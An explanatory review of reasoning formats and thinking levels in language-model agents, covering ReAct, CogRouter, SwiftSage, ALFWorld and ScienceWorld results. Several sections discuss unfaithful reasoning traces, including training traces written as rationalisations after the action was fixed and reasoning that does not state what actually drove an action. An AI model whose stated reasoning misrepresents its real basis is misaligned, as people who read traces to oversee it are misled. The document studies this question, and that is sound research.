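# Prescribed reasoning formats and thinking levels in language-model agents: their effect on actions and the faithfulness of the stated reasoning

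## Agents that write down their reasoning before they act

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model repeatedly receives an observation from an environment, such as a website, a file system or a simulated kitchen, and issues an action. Many agents write a passage of reasoning, called a trace, before they act. Some follow a prescribed reasoning format, which is an instruction that specifies what the trace must contain and how tags or labelled fields separate it from the action. The more elaborate formats add thinking levels, which are named grades of reasoning that range from instinctive to strategic. The agent first picks a level, and each level has its own required content.

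People who design these formats usually hope that writing down reasoning will improve the agent's actions and show people why it took them. But writing might improve the actions even when the stated reasons aren't the agent's actual reasons.

### The agent loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompt, reads the model's answer, passes the action to the environment and feeds the result back to the model. It repeats these steps without human intervention.

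Suppose the task is to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The first observation lists two cabinets, a sink and a countertop. The agent writes a trace, perhaps that it must find a cloth, wash it and then place it, and that cloths are often in cabinets. It then issues the action "go to cabinet 1". The environment returns the observation that cabinet 1 is closed. The agent writes another short trace and issues "open cabinet 1", which reveals a cloth. It takes the cloth, goes to the sink, cleans the cloth, goes to the countertop and puts it down. The task takes seven actions if the cloth is in the first cabinet, as it is here.

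The mistakes these agents make are fairly mundane. In *Towards Autonomous Agents*, Dutta and Hsiao (2024) saw a small open model pick up a hand towel on a task that called for a cloth. It then kept trying to clean and place the towel until it ran out of steps. Other models they tested repeatedly went back for an object that was not there.

Dutta and Hsiao also give a compact notation for the loop. Let s be everything in the prompt at step i, including the goal and the history so far. Then:

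tᵢ ~ π(t | sᵢ)

aᵢ ~ π(a | sᵢ, tᵢ)

oᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here π is the language model, which produces a trace t and then an action a, and f is the environment, which returns the next observation o. An agent in direct mode skips the first line and draws its action from sᵢ alone.

The function f does not take the trace as an input, so the trace can affect the task only through what the model does next. The model draws its action from both sᵢ, which contains everything it had when it wrote the trace, and tᵢ, the trace itself. Nothing in the loop forces it to use one rather than the other. Much of the later argument about whether traces matter depends on the model having both.

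### ReAct and the idea of a thought as an action

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of mixing written thoughts with actions. Researchers already knew that models answer some questions better when they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Others had used models to choose actions in interactive environments. *ReAct* combined the two by expanding the agent's choices from A, the set of actions the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A choice from L is a thought. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context the model uses to choose its next move.

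Letting an agent write down its reasoning before it acts is simple to implement. In the version Dutta and Hsiao ran, when the harness finds a line containing "think:", it returns "OK." instead of an observation.

Yao and colleagues gave the model worked examples to imitate, with no written rules about what a thought should contain. In the examples for household tasks, thoughts broke the goal into parts, recorded which parts were done, stated the next part, or applied common sense about where an object might be. Thoughts and actions alternated strictly in question answering, which depends mostly on reasoning, but in household tasks, which can take many actions, the model chose when to write a thought. In both interactive environments they tested, agents that wrote thoughts succeeded more often than agents that didn't.

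Later researchers have often used the name ReAct for a stricter format. For its comparison runs, *Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to write a labelled thought before every action and called this ReAct. A "ReAct" score from 2026 may therefore describe a more rigid format than the 2022 version, in which models wrote thoughts only occasionally.

The original method also keeps old thoughts in the context, so a plan written at the first step is still there at the tenth. By contrast, the prompt template that Yang and colleagues print for their own agents lists recent observations and the actions taken, but not earlier traces. If the harness follows that template literally, each trace is dropped after the next action and can affect later ones only through the action history. A long strategic plan would then be less useful.

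### Formats, native reasoning and effort settings

Three different arrangements produce text that people call "thinking", and experiments on one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

A prescribed format is written in the prompt. Yang and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to put a level number inside one pair of tags, its reasoning inside a second pair and its action inside a third. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change the required content, and a model with no special training can try to follow the format.

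Developers train models with native reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write at length in a thinking block before they answer, whether or not the prompt sets a format. This training shapes what the models write there, and a user's instructions may have limited influence on it.

An effort setting, with values such as low and high, controls how much native reasoning a model does but not what that reasoning contains. The simplest version is an on/off switch, which determines whether the model reasons but not for how long. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026) compared two ways of generating animated explanations using Qwen3-14B, an open model whose thinking a user can turn on or off for each request. With thinking on, the model always reasoned, and the median amount was 3,370 tokens (word fragments) for one output format and 3,686 for the other.

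These arrangements can also be combined. Yang and colleagues gave the ReAct prompt to small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, so a native trace and a prompted thought could both precede one action. This complicates the seemingly simple comparison between "thinking" and "no thinking", because a model can still reason natively when the prompt has no reasoning format, and can still write a trace that the prompt requires when native reasoning is off. A study that makes this comparison has to specify both settings.

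### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Much of the evidence on thinking levels comes from two simulated environments that work entirely in text.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of an existing set of robot household tasks. It has six kinds of task: pick up an object and place it somewhere; examine an object under a lamp; clean, heat or cool an object and then place it (three kinds); and find and place two objects of the same kind. The 120 rooms are split equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The agent cannot see inside a closed drawer, so it spends a good part of most tasks searching. When an action fails, the environment returns only "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues set aside 134 tasks for evaluation, in rooms that the agent never sees in training.

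Yang and colleagues allowed an agent 30 steps per ALFWorld task and listed the available actions at every step. Dutta and Hsiao allowed 50 steps. Yao and colleagues note that a task can take even an expert policy more than 50 steps, so some tasks may be impossible to finish within 30, however well the agent reasons. Success rates from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable. Dutta and Hsiao also dropped two of their fourteen tasks because the environment failed to register that the agents had finished them.

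*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 kinds of task on ten topics from elementary-school science, including changes of state, electrical circuits and plant genetics. Its simulator models heat, simple circuits, some chemical reactions and the life stages of living things. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to the workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, and puts the fork in a blue box if the bulb lights or a green box if it does not. The agent has 25 types of action and about 200,000 possible combinations of action and object at each step, most of them pointless.

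Wang and colleagues stop a run after 100 steps, as do Yang and colleagues. The reference solutions that Yang and colleagues use average 94.3 steps for the longest group of tasks, so an agent has about six steps to spare on a typical task in that group. The environment also awards partial credit for subgoals, so the average score and the success rate (the share of tasks completed within the limit) can differ widely. In Yang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o averaged 57 points out of 100 on ScienceWorld but completed 22.5% of the tasks.

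*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) still tests agents in both environments. It says ScienceWorld requires more common sense but varies less in where objects appear, because every task takes place in the same ten-room house. An agent trained in ScienceWorld could therefore do well partly by learning where things are in that house.

### Two ways of training an agent

Prompting leaves a model's parameters alone. Training changes them, and two methods recur in this literature.

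In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects examples that pair a situation with the text the model should produce, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. If the examples contain traces, the model learns to imitate them, including any faults. Yang and colleagues built their examples from GPT-4o's successful runs in 500 instances of each environment, then added traces to those runs.

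In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward based on the outcome of each attempt. Training then makes the choices in better-rewarded attempts more likely and those in worse-rewarded attempts less likely. Yang and colleagues have the model attempt each task eight times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and keeps to the tag format throughout, and 0 otherwise. An inaccurate reasoning trace followed by the right action therefore receives the same reward as an accurate one.

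### Benefit, dependence and faithfulness

A reasoning trace can be good in several senses. For example, an agent might have to put a mug on a desk, with a prompt that contains two worked examples. In both examples, the mug happens to be beside the coffee machine. The agent writes, "Mugs are usually near the coffee machine, so I will look there first," and goes there.

To test whether writing a reasoning trace improves an agent's actions, a researcher runs the agent on many tasks with traces and many without, then compares the success rates, since a single run cannot show whether the trace helped.

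A researcher can test whether an agent's action depends on its reasoning trace by editing the trace before the agent acts. For example, she changes "near the coffee machine" to "in the cabinet", leaves everything else as it was, and watches where the agent goes. If it now heads for the cabinet, the action causally depends on the trace. If it still goes to the coffee machine, the sentence did not affect where it went, at least on this occasion. Dependence does not imply benefit, since a trace can also lead an agent to the wrong cupboard. If removing traces lowers the success rate, they must change some actions, so the agent's behavior depends on them in a weak sense. But that result doesn't show whether the content of the traces matters or whether almost any text of that length would have helped as much.

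A trace is faithful if it states the considerations that actually produced the action. To test this, the researcher now leaves the trace alone and edits the worked examples so that both mugs are in a drawer. If the agent then writes that mugs are usually in drawers and goes to a drawer, the examples produced that sentence, but the trace doesn't mention them. The trace is therefore unfaithful in this sense, even though it steered the action.

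The trace was faithful in one respect, because the agent did act on the reason it gave. But a person who reads traces to predict an agent's behaviour also needs to know what led the agent to that reason. Someone who took the sentence about coffee machines at face value would wrongly expect the same behaviour under a different prompt.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of file-handling histories that differed in whether a file was locked. When the experimenters gave the agent the locked version with reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 59 of 122 pairs with one model and 155 of 303 with another, about half in each case. This is good evidence that written reasoning can drive an action, even a mistaken one, but it doesn't show why a model writes the reasoning it does when nobody interferes.

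In 2022, Yao and colleagues did not separate dependence from faithfulness. They held that people could inspect the traces to learn the "decision basis" of an agent's actions, and they showed that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts. The editing result supports the claim that an agent's actions depend on its written thoughts, but the claim about the decision basis concerns faithfulness and needs separate evidence.

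To produce traces for fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the task, the history and the already chosen next action, and asked for a thinking process that leads to that action. The required fields cover matters such as the current state, the available actions and why the chosen one is best, but none records that the action came first. Each trace is therefore a rationalisation, a justification written for an action that was already fixed. This does not show that the trained model rationalises when it acts, because it writes the trace before the action, and the trace may well influence what follows. But the model learned to imitate the appearance of reasoning towards a decision from examples in which the decision had already been made.

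## The four thinking levels and what each makes the model write

The tagged format that Yang and colleagues use is part of CogRouter, a framework they released in February 2026 and published that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They designed it because the steps of a single task need very different amounts of thought. An agent looking for a thermometer has to work out which rooms to search and in what order, but once it has opened the bathroom door, the obvious next action is to go in. In their plain-language conference summary, Yang and colleagues call it inefficient to think equally hard at every step.

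### The prompt

At each step, the model writes a level number from 1 to 4, its reasoning, and one action, in that order and each inside its own pair of tags. The prompt gives every level a name and a short description, then shows an example output for each level, with placeholders for the model's own text.

At Level 1 (Instinctive Response), the model's reasoning is always the same sentence, which it copies before acting: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." At Levels 2 (Situational Awareness), 3 (Experience Integration) and 4 (Strategic Planning), the model writes its reasoning in labelled fields.

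| Field | What the model writes there | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What it has to accomplish | 3, 4 |
| Current state | Its situation and what it is carrying | 2, 3, 4 |
| Available actions | Which actions are valid now | 2, 3, 4 |
| Reflection | How well its recent actions worked and what it learned | 3, 4 |
| Evaluation | How effective each candidate action might be | 4 |
| Reasoning | Which action is best, and why | 2, 3, 4 |

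From Level 2 upwards, each level keeps all the fields of the level below. Level 4 therefore adds three fields to Level 2 rather than using a different method of reasoning. The instruction for the Reasoning field changes slightly. At Level 3 the model is told to choose based on experience, and at Level 4 it is told to use "strategic reasoning".

Some of these fields mostly repeat the prompt. The Goal field restates the task description, which is in the prompt at every step. In ALFWorld, the prompt also lists every action the agent can currently take, so the model can fill in the Available actions field by copying. But in ScienceWorld, the prompt lists only action patterns, such as "open" followed by an object, so the model has to work out which objects fit them.

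The Evaluation field has a similar problem. ScienceWorld allows far too many actions for a model to assess them all, so the model has to choose a shortlist first, and the format has no field for explaining that choice. Yang and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens during reinforcement learning, so even in ALFWorld a model can't discuss a long list of actions in much detail.

Reasoning is always the last field, where the model names its choice. At Levels 2 to 4, the model has normally already written the action before it reaches the action tags, and only has to repeat it in the right form. At Level 1, the model first writes its choice inside the action tags.

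### Three choices in sequence

Yang and colleagues describe each step as three draws from the same model. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, with ℓᵢ for the level, these are:

ℓᵢ ~ π(ℓ | sᵢ)

tᵢ ~ π(t | sᵢ, ℓᵢ)

aᵢ ~ π(a | sᵢ, tᵢ)

The model picks a thinking level based on the history, writes a trace that suits that level, and then picks an action based on both the history and the trace.

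Because the level comes first, the model has to estimate how difficult a step is before writing any analysis of it, even when it chooses to plan strategically. The format also doesn't let the model change level partway through a trace. If a complication comes up while the model is writing at Level 2, it still has to finish the step and issue an action before it can move to Level 4 on the next step.

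The last of the three formulas leaves out ℓᵢ, which implies that the level affects the action only through the trace. The level can also affect the action directly, because its number is still in the model's context when the model writes the action. Yang and colleagues do include the level when they calculate how confidently the model predicts an action, using π(a | s, ℓ, t).

In normal operation the two expressions give the same probability, because a correctly formatted trace reveals its own level. For example, the fixed sentence appears only at Level 1, and an Evaluation field appears only at Level 4. The level number could still affect the action. Testing this would require editing the output so that the number and the trace disagree, for instance by putting the number 2 in front of a Level 4 trace.

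Level 1 is close to direct mode, except that the model writes a number and a seven-word sentence before it acts. That sentence is the same in every situation, so it can't carry any information about the current one.

### One step at all four levels

In a case study from ScienceWorld, Yang and colleagues follow a trained agent that has to find a thermometer and measure the temperature of an unknown substance. It makes an overall plan at Level 4, then moves between rooms and handles objects mostly at Level 1. When it finds a locked door, it switches to Level 3 to reconsider.

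The traces below show how an agent might handle a locked door at each level. The field names and the Level 1 sentence come from the prompt. The rest of the wording and the details of the situation are invented.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway. It has searched the kitchen without finding a thermometer and has just learned that the workshop door is locked. In all four versions, it issues the action "go to greenhouse".

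At Level 1, it writes:

> Okay, I think I have finished thinking.

At Level 2, it writes:

> Current state: I am in the hallway, carrying nothing, and the workshop door is locked. Available actions: go to the kitchen, the living room or the greenhouse; look around. Reasoning: I cannot enter the workshop and the greenhouse is open, so I will go there.

At Level 3, it repeats the current state and the available actions, adds a goal and a reflection, and gives a different reason:

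> Goal: Find the thermometer and measure the temperature of the unknown substance. Reflection: The kitchen had no thermometer, and trying the workshop door again would waste a step. Reasoning: I should search a room I have not seen yet, so I will go to the greenhouse.

At Level 4, it keeps all of that except the final field, and compares the options before choosing:

> Evaluation: I have already searched the kitchen. The living room is unlikely to hold instruments. The greenhouse may have a thermometer for the plants. I would learn nothing new by looking around. Reasoning: The greenhouse is the most likely of the rooms I have not searched, so I will go there.

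Written out in full, the four traces have 7, 45, 75 and 106 words.

The prompt contains the same recent actions and observations at every level, so even at Level 1 the agent can take into account that the kitchen was empty and the workshop was locked. If it then goes to the greenhouse, the Level 1 output doesn't show whether it did so for the reasons in the Level 4 trace or simply picked an open door.

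### The analogy with human skill

Yang and colleagues base the levels on ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), the psychologist John Anderson's theory of how skills become automatic. As they present it, human thinking ranges from effortful reasoning with declarative knowledge (facts a person has to recall) to the automatic use of procedural knowledge (rules that link a situation to an action). Practice turns the facts into rules, as when someone who once had to look for each letter on a keyboard learns to type whole words automatically.

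They match each level to a part of this theory. Level 4 corresponds to fully declarative reasoning and Level 3 to knowledge compilation. At Level 2, a person would follow learned rules while keeping the situation in working memory. At Level 1, the compiled rules would run without using working memory.

The analogy has problems. A typist becomes automatic only after a lot of practice, but any model that can follow the prompt can choose Level 1, and so write almost nothing, on its first step in an unfamiliar house. The action that follows may be well practised or a guess, and the trace looks the same in both cases. The model also keeps using something that resembles working memory, since it can still draw on the whole prompt.

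Level 3 is an odd match for knowledge compilation, which changes how a person behaves from then on. A Level 3 reflection doesn't change the model's parameters, and if the harness drops old traces after each action, as the printed template implies, the reflection is lost. The agent in the example would then have to work out again on the next step that the workshop isn't worth another try.

The order is also different. A person learning a skill passes through its stages and usually does not return to the beginning every few minutes. The agent in the thermometer task went from Level 4 to Level 1 and then to Level 3 within about ten steps.

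Training resembles practice more than choosing a level does. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees many examples in which a good action follows the fixed Level 1 sentence, so it learns to produce good actions without writing out reasons. After training, it uses Level 1 in more than half of its ALFWorld steps. This is at least somewhat like a skill becoming automatic, but all four levels use the same parameters, and training also changes how the model behaves at Level 4.

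ACT-R seems to have served mainly as a source of names and of ideas about what a trace should contain. None of the paper's formulas uses a quantity from the theory. Yang and colleagues could have called the levels A, B, C and D without changing the fields, though the names themselves might affect how the agent behaves.

### Length, content and label change together

Suppose an agent completes more tasks when it is forced to use Level 4 on every step than when it is forced to use Level 2 on the same tasks. The Level 4 traces differ from the Level 2 traces in at least three ways, and any of them could have caused the improvement, so the result doesn't by itself show that strategic planning helps.

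Higher thinking levels make the model write longer reasoning traces. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, and later tokens can use the results of that computation. A longer trace therefore gives the model more computation before it acts, regardless of its wording.

The extra fields also change the content of the reasoning, putting the goal, past mistakes and a comparison of options close to the point where the model chooses. Designers of such formats expect them to help for this reason. Even if they are right, the benefit might come from one field, such as Reflection, while Evaluation only adds tokens.

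Finally, the label is different. The model has just written "4", which the prompt describes as Strategic Planning. Training may have taught it to associate that number with certain kinds of action, and an untrained model may respond to the word "strategic" in a way that has little to do with the fields.

A researcher could separate these explanations by varying length, label and content one at a time. To test length, she could replace the contents of the Level 4 fields with the same amount of irrelevant text. To test the label, she could have the harness insert the number 2 and then let the model continue with a Level 4 trace. To test content, she could shorten all six fields until the trace was as long as a Level 2 trace.

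These tests would be hard to interpret with a trained agent. The agent never sees a Level 4 trace full of irrelevant text during training, so a drop in its success rate might just mean that the text was unfamiliar. Training several agents on altered formats would be better, but it would take more compute. One such format could pair the number 4 with the short template and the number 2 with the long one.

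Yang and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see whether it matters. They varied how they measured the model's confidence, how they prepared it for reinforcement learning, and whether they applied their confidence-based adjustment to failed attempts, but they didn't change the four templates. These experiments can support claims about how to train an agent to choose between the levels, but they don't show what makes a Level 4 trace useful when it is useful.

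Comparing levels within an agent's normal runs would be even less informative, because the agent chooses its own level. If it saves Level 4 for difficult steps, Level 4 steps could have worse outcomes than Level 1 steps even if the extra reasoning always helped.

### Dividing fast and slow thinking between two models

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design, comes closer to the idea of a compiled skill. It uses one model for fast thinking and another for slow thinking. The design was inspired by dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slower, analytical System 2.

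The fast module, Swift, is a small model with 770 million parameters that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on successful ScienceWorld runs from a hand-built program that searches for the shortest solution. Its input is the last ten actions and their results, the current room, the inventory and the rooms it has visited. It outputs the next action without writing a trace.

The slow module, Sage, uses GPT-4 and two prompts. In response to the planning prompt, GPT-4 answers five questions, which cover:

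- which objects the task needs and where they might be
- which of them the agent has not collected yet
- what the important subgoals are
- which subgoals are complete and which comes next
- whether the agent has made any mistakes and how to fix them

GPT-4 responds to the second prompt by turning the next subgoal into a list of actions, typically about five. The harness carries these out and then returns control to Swift.

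Lin and colleagues wrote four rules that determine when to switch models, so neither model makes that choice. Sage takes over if five steps in a row have earned no reward, if Swift proposes an invalid action, if Swift is about to make a critical decision such as giving a final answer, or if an observation suggests that something has gone wrong. A locked door would presumably trigger the last rule. The reward rule works only where the environment reports partial progress during a task, as ScienceWorld does.

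SwiftSage scored an average of 84.7 out of 100 on ScienceWorld, compared with 36.4 for ReAct with GPT-4. It also used fewer language-model tokens per action (about 757, compared with 1,971 for ReAct) because Swift handled many steps and Sage planned several actions at once.

Swift, a small model that wrote no reasoning, scored 49.2 on its own, which is also higher than ReAct, which used GPT-4 with written thoughts. But Swift had learned from many solved examples of the same kinds of task, while the ReAct agent had only one or two example runs for each kind. The result is therefore good evidence that practice helps in this environment, but weak evidence about the value of written reasoning.

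Swift's failures also resemble those of a habit. When something unexpected happened, such as a stove being broken, it tended to repeat useless actions. Its training runs contained only correct actions, so they included no examples of recovering from a mistake.

Adding Sage raised the score from 49.2 to 84.7. This comparison combines even more differences than one between Level 1 and Level 4, since Sage uses a much larger model, has different training and instructions, and plans several actions ahead. In a small ablation on the planning questions, Lin and colleagues found that the agent gained about 2 points on short tasks when the second prompt included the answers about objects and subgoals as well as those about progress and mistakes. This suggests that the additional content helped a little, though it also made the prompt longer.

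Lin and colleagues thought that future agents should learn when to switch instead of relying on hand-written rules. CogRouter does this with a single model that writes the level number itself.

### Tagging the kind of thinking

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses tags with a single model, but its agent tags each step by the kind of thinking, such as planning, exploration or reflection, rather than the amount. Two of the paper's five authors, Zhaopeng Tu and Xiaolong Li, later worked on CogRouter.

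Zhang and colleagues were concerned that rewarding only final success also reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning that happens to end well. They therefore added rewards for actions that contribute to solving the problem, which a program identifies during the task using fixed rules. Training combines these rewards with the reward for the final outcome. In CogRouter, by contrast, an agent that reflects sensibly on a locked door is rewarded for doing so only if it completes the task.

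With this method, a model with seven billion parameters succeeded on 83.6% of the hardest set of unseen tasks. CogRouter's best average is 82.3%, but it covers ALFWorld and ScienceWorld together, so the two figures don't show which format is better.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their gains to better reasoning, noting that the agent took fewer redundant actions and recovered from errors more often. These are improvements in the agent's actions, and rewarding useful actions could produce both even if its written plans and reflections were no more accurate than before.

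## Asking for reasoning in the prompt, without training

CogRouter and RLVMR train a model to use their formats. Many developers can only edit the prompt, so they need to know how much an agent improves when they ask it to reason. The answer seemed fairly clear in 2022, but later experiments have made it harder to say what caused the improvement or whether to expect one.

### ReAct against acting alone

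Yao and colleagues ran their comparison with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each type of ALFWorld task, they wrote thoughts into three solved examples and built six prompts, one for each ordered pair of examples. The acting-only agent received the same examples with the thoughts deleted.

The ReAct agent completed 71% of the 134 tasks with its best prompt, while the acting-only agent completed 45% with its own best prompt. ReAct's success rate depended heavily on the choice of examples, averaging 57% over the six prompts and dropping to 48% with the worst one. It still completed between 33% and 90% more tasks than the acting-only agent with all six.

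The two agents' scores were closer within each task type than overall. For example, they scored 92% and 88% on simple pick-and-place tasks, and both scored 41% on tasks with two objects. Averaged equally over the six types, ReAct scored 75% and acting alone scored 64%. The 64% is far above the overall 45% for acting alone, probably because each per-type score comes from whichever prompt worked best for that type. If so, picking good examples for each type closes more than half of the 26-point gap.

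On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent has to buy a product that meets a written request. With one example in the prompt, the success rate over 500 requests was 40.0% for ReAct and 30.1% for acting without reasoning. Human experts reached 59.6%.

On ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues also tried example thoughts that covered only the state of the environment and what the agent still had to do. The best prompt with these thoughts scored 53%, 18 points below the best ReAct prompt. They noticed that the agent often lost track of its subgoals and struggled to guess where an object might be. This is some evidence that the content of the example thoughts matters, but the narrower thoughts also came more often, which could explain part of the difference.

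Outside researchers can't repeat the original ReAct runs. Dutta and Hsiao point out that PaLM-540B isn't public and that in January 2024 OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 model on which ReAct had scored 78.4%. They instead prompted eight small open models in the ReAct style, and success rates ranged from 8% to 62% depending on the model. They didn't run those models without thoughts, so their results don't show whether the thoughts helped.

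### Replacing the example thoughts

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, investigated which part of a ReAct prompt accounts for its performance. They kept the ALFWorld set-up and edited only the solved examples. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on all 134 tasks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 tasks to save money.

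If an agent succeeds because the example thoughts teach it how to reason, then worse example thoughts should produce a worse agent. Verma and colleagues tried several replacements:

- **Placebo:** a stock prompting phrase that contains nothing about the task.
- **Failures:** two invalid actions, each followed by the environment's "Nothing happens", and no guidance on what to do next.
- **Failures explained:** the same invalid actions, each with a thought about why it failed, for instance because the agent wasn't holding the spray bottle.
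- **All at the start:** the original thoughts, merged into one long thought before the first action.

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, in percent.

| Model | Original thoughts | Placebo | Failures | Failures explained | All at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 41 | 47 | 44.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 36.6 | 43.3 |
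| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30 | 53.3 | 30 | 50 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning has little to do with ReAct's success. The GPT results mostly support this conclusion. With placebo thoughts, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed three more of 134 tasks and GPT-3.5 Instruct completed five fewer, differences that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 completed eight more of 60.

But Claude 3 Opus completed 16 fewer of the 60 tasks, the largest change in the placebo column. It also did much worse when the examples explained their failures. Claude was the strongest of the four models with the original examples, so it may have been the only one able to use them. This is a guess, since it rests on one model and 60 tasks.

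The results with failure examples are perhaps the most damaging for ReAct. As Verma and colleagues describe them, these examples seem to contain no thoughts, which would make this condition close to acting without reasoning. GPT-4 completed 30 of its 60 tasks with the failure examples and 14 with the original thoughts. The other three models did about as well as before or better. However, the failure examples also showed the agents what an invalid action looks like, which the original examples never did, so removing the thoughts wasn't the only change.

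This doesn't settle whether the thoughts an agent writes for itself are useful. Suppose the example thoughts contain only a stock phrase, and the agent has to find a soap bottle. If it copies the phrase before each action and its success rate is unchanged, it didn't need to write thoughts about the task. If it instead writes that soap bottles are usually near a sink, the example thoughts were unnecessary, but its own thought may have helped it decide where to look.

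Verma and colleagues don't report which of these happened, and they left the quality of the generated thoughts to future research. They report that the next action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models had trouble turning thoughts into actions, but without the rate of invalid actions at other steps, we can't tell whether writing a thought made invalid actions more likely.

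The agents' success depended far more on which tasks the examples showed than on the thoughts written in them. When both examples came from a different type of task, success fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models copy similar solutions rather than reason. Missing commands might also explain this result, since an agent that has only seen examples of cooling an object has never seen the command for cleaning one. But they can't explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% in another test, where the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two. The second object needs the same commands as the first.

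The experiment is good evidence that a ReAct prompt can work for reasons unrelated to its example thoughts. But all of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may be quite different in current models.

### How often an agent should plan

Three of the four models Verma and colleagues tested did better when all the example thoughts came before the first action. This suggests that thinking at many separate steps may hurt performance even if thinking once helps.

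In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent plans. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B, without training it, to write a plan every k steps (k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Between plans, the agent issued only actions, and its latest plan stayed in the context. They also tested an agent that never planned. They ran each version 100 times in two environments: Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, and a maze-like graph in which the agent sees only nearby nodes.

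Agents that planned at intermediate frequencies did best in both environments. Agents that planned at every step wrote the most text and did worse than those that planned less often. Paglieri and colleagues saw the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a third environment, although the best frequency varied.

They explain this by comparing the benefit of a new plan with its cost. The benefit is the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the old plan:

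A = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

Here c is the agent's context, p is a plan, and V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows that plan. An agent should write a new plan only when A is greater than the cost:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Planning adds text, takes time, and can do harm by making the agent change course too often. Paglieri and colleagues model this harm as k_noise · f · (1 − Q), where f is the planning frequency, Q is the average quality of the plans and k_noise is a constant. Perfect plans (Q = 1) would cause no such harm, however often the agent wrote them. With mediocre plans, the agent might head for the left branch of the graph, decide one step later that the right branch looks better, and then change its mind again.

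Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure the noise cost separately. But in the graph environment, the agent that planned at every step backtracked more than any other, as the explanation predicts. They mention that longer contexts might also have distracted it.

Paglieri and colleagues present this as a weakness of ReAct, but it applies to the stricter format now called ReAct. The household agents of 2022 produced only occasional thoughts, which put them closer to the intermediate frequencies that did well here.

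Paglieri and colleagues tried letting the agent decide when to plan, using instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models often either planned at every step or never planned. This was so unreliable that they left it out of their comparison of untrained agents. Choosing among four thinking levels requires a finer version of the same judgement, which suggests that prompting for it without training would also be unreliable.

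They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make the decision. After fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, it scored slightly higher in Crafter than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model (0.387 versus 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage, the agent that could plan did worse than one that only acted.

### The "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described another way to make thinking optional. Agents often act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's booking. Anthropic added a tool called "think", whose only input is text.

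Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, quotes the tool's definition and remarks that the tool "does nothing at all". According to the description Claude receives, the tool won't fetch new information or change the database and only appends the thought to the log, so a call to it is almost exactly a ReAct thought.

Anthropic reported that a "think tool" brought remarkable improvements in Claude's tool use in complex tasks, including how well it followed policies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new 'think tool' lets Claude take notes to solve complex problems*, the gains came from combining the tool with example prompts. Because such examples can also tell the model what to check, the combined result doesn't show how much space for thinking helps on its own.

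Anthropic has since added a note to its post recommending extended thinking, Claude's native reasoning, over the tool in most cases. According to the note, extended thinking gives similar benefits and performs better. A developer using a recent Claude model is therefore often choosing between a prompted format and the model's native reasoning, so comparisons with acting without reasoning are less relevant than in 2022.

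### What tags and fields cost

Prescribing a format prompts the model to reason, but it also restricts how the model writes. That restriction might cancel some of the benefit of reasoning.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this on single questions, without an environment. It compared answers in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, averaging over nine variants of each prompt. XML is the closest to CogRouter's format because it also puts each part between a pair of tags. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. In the last column, the prompt also specified one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

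| Model | Free text | XML, no set fields | XML, set fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 79.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 60.5 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

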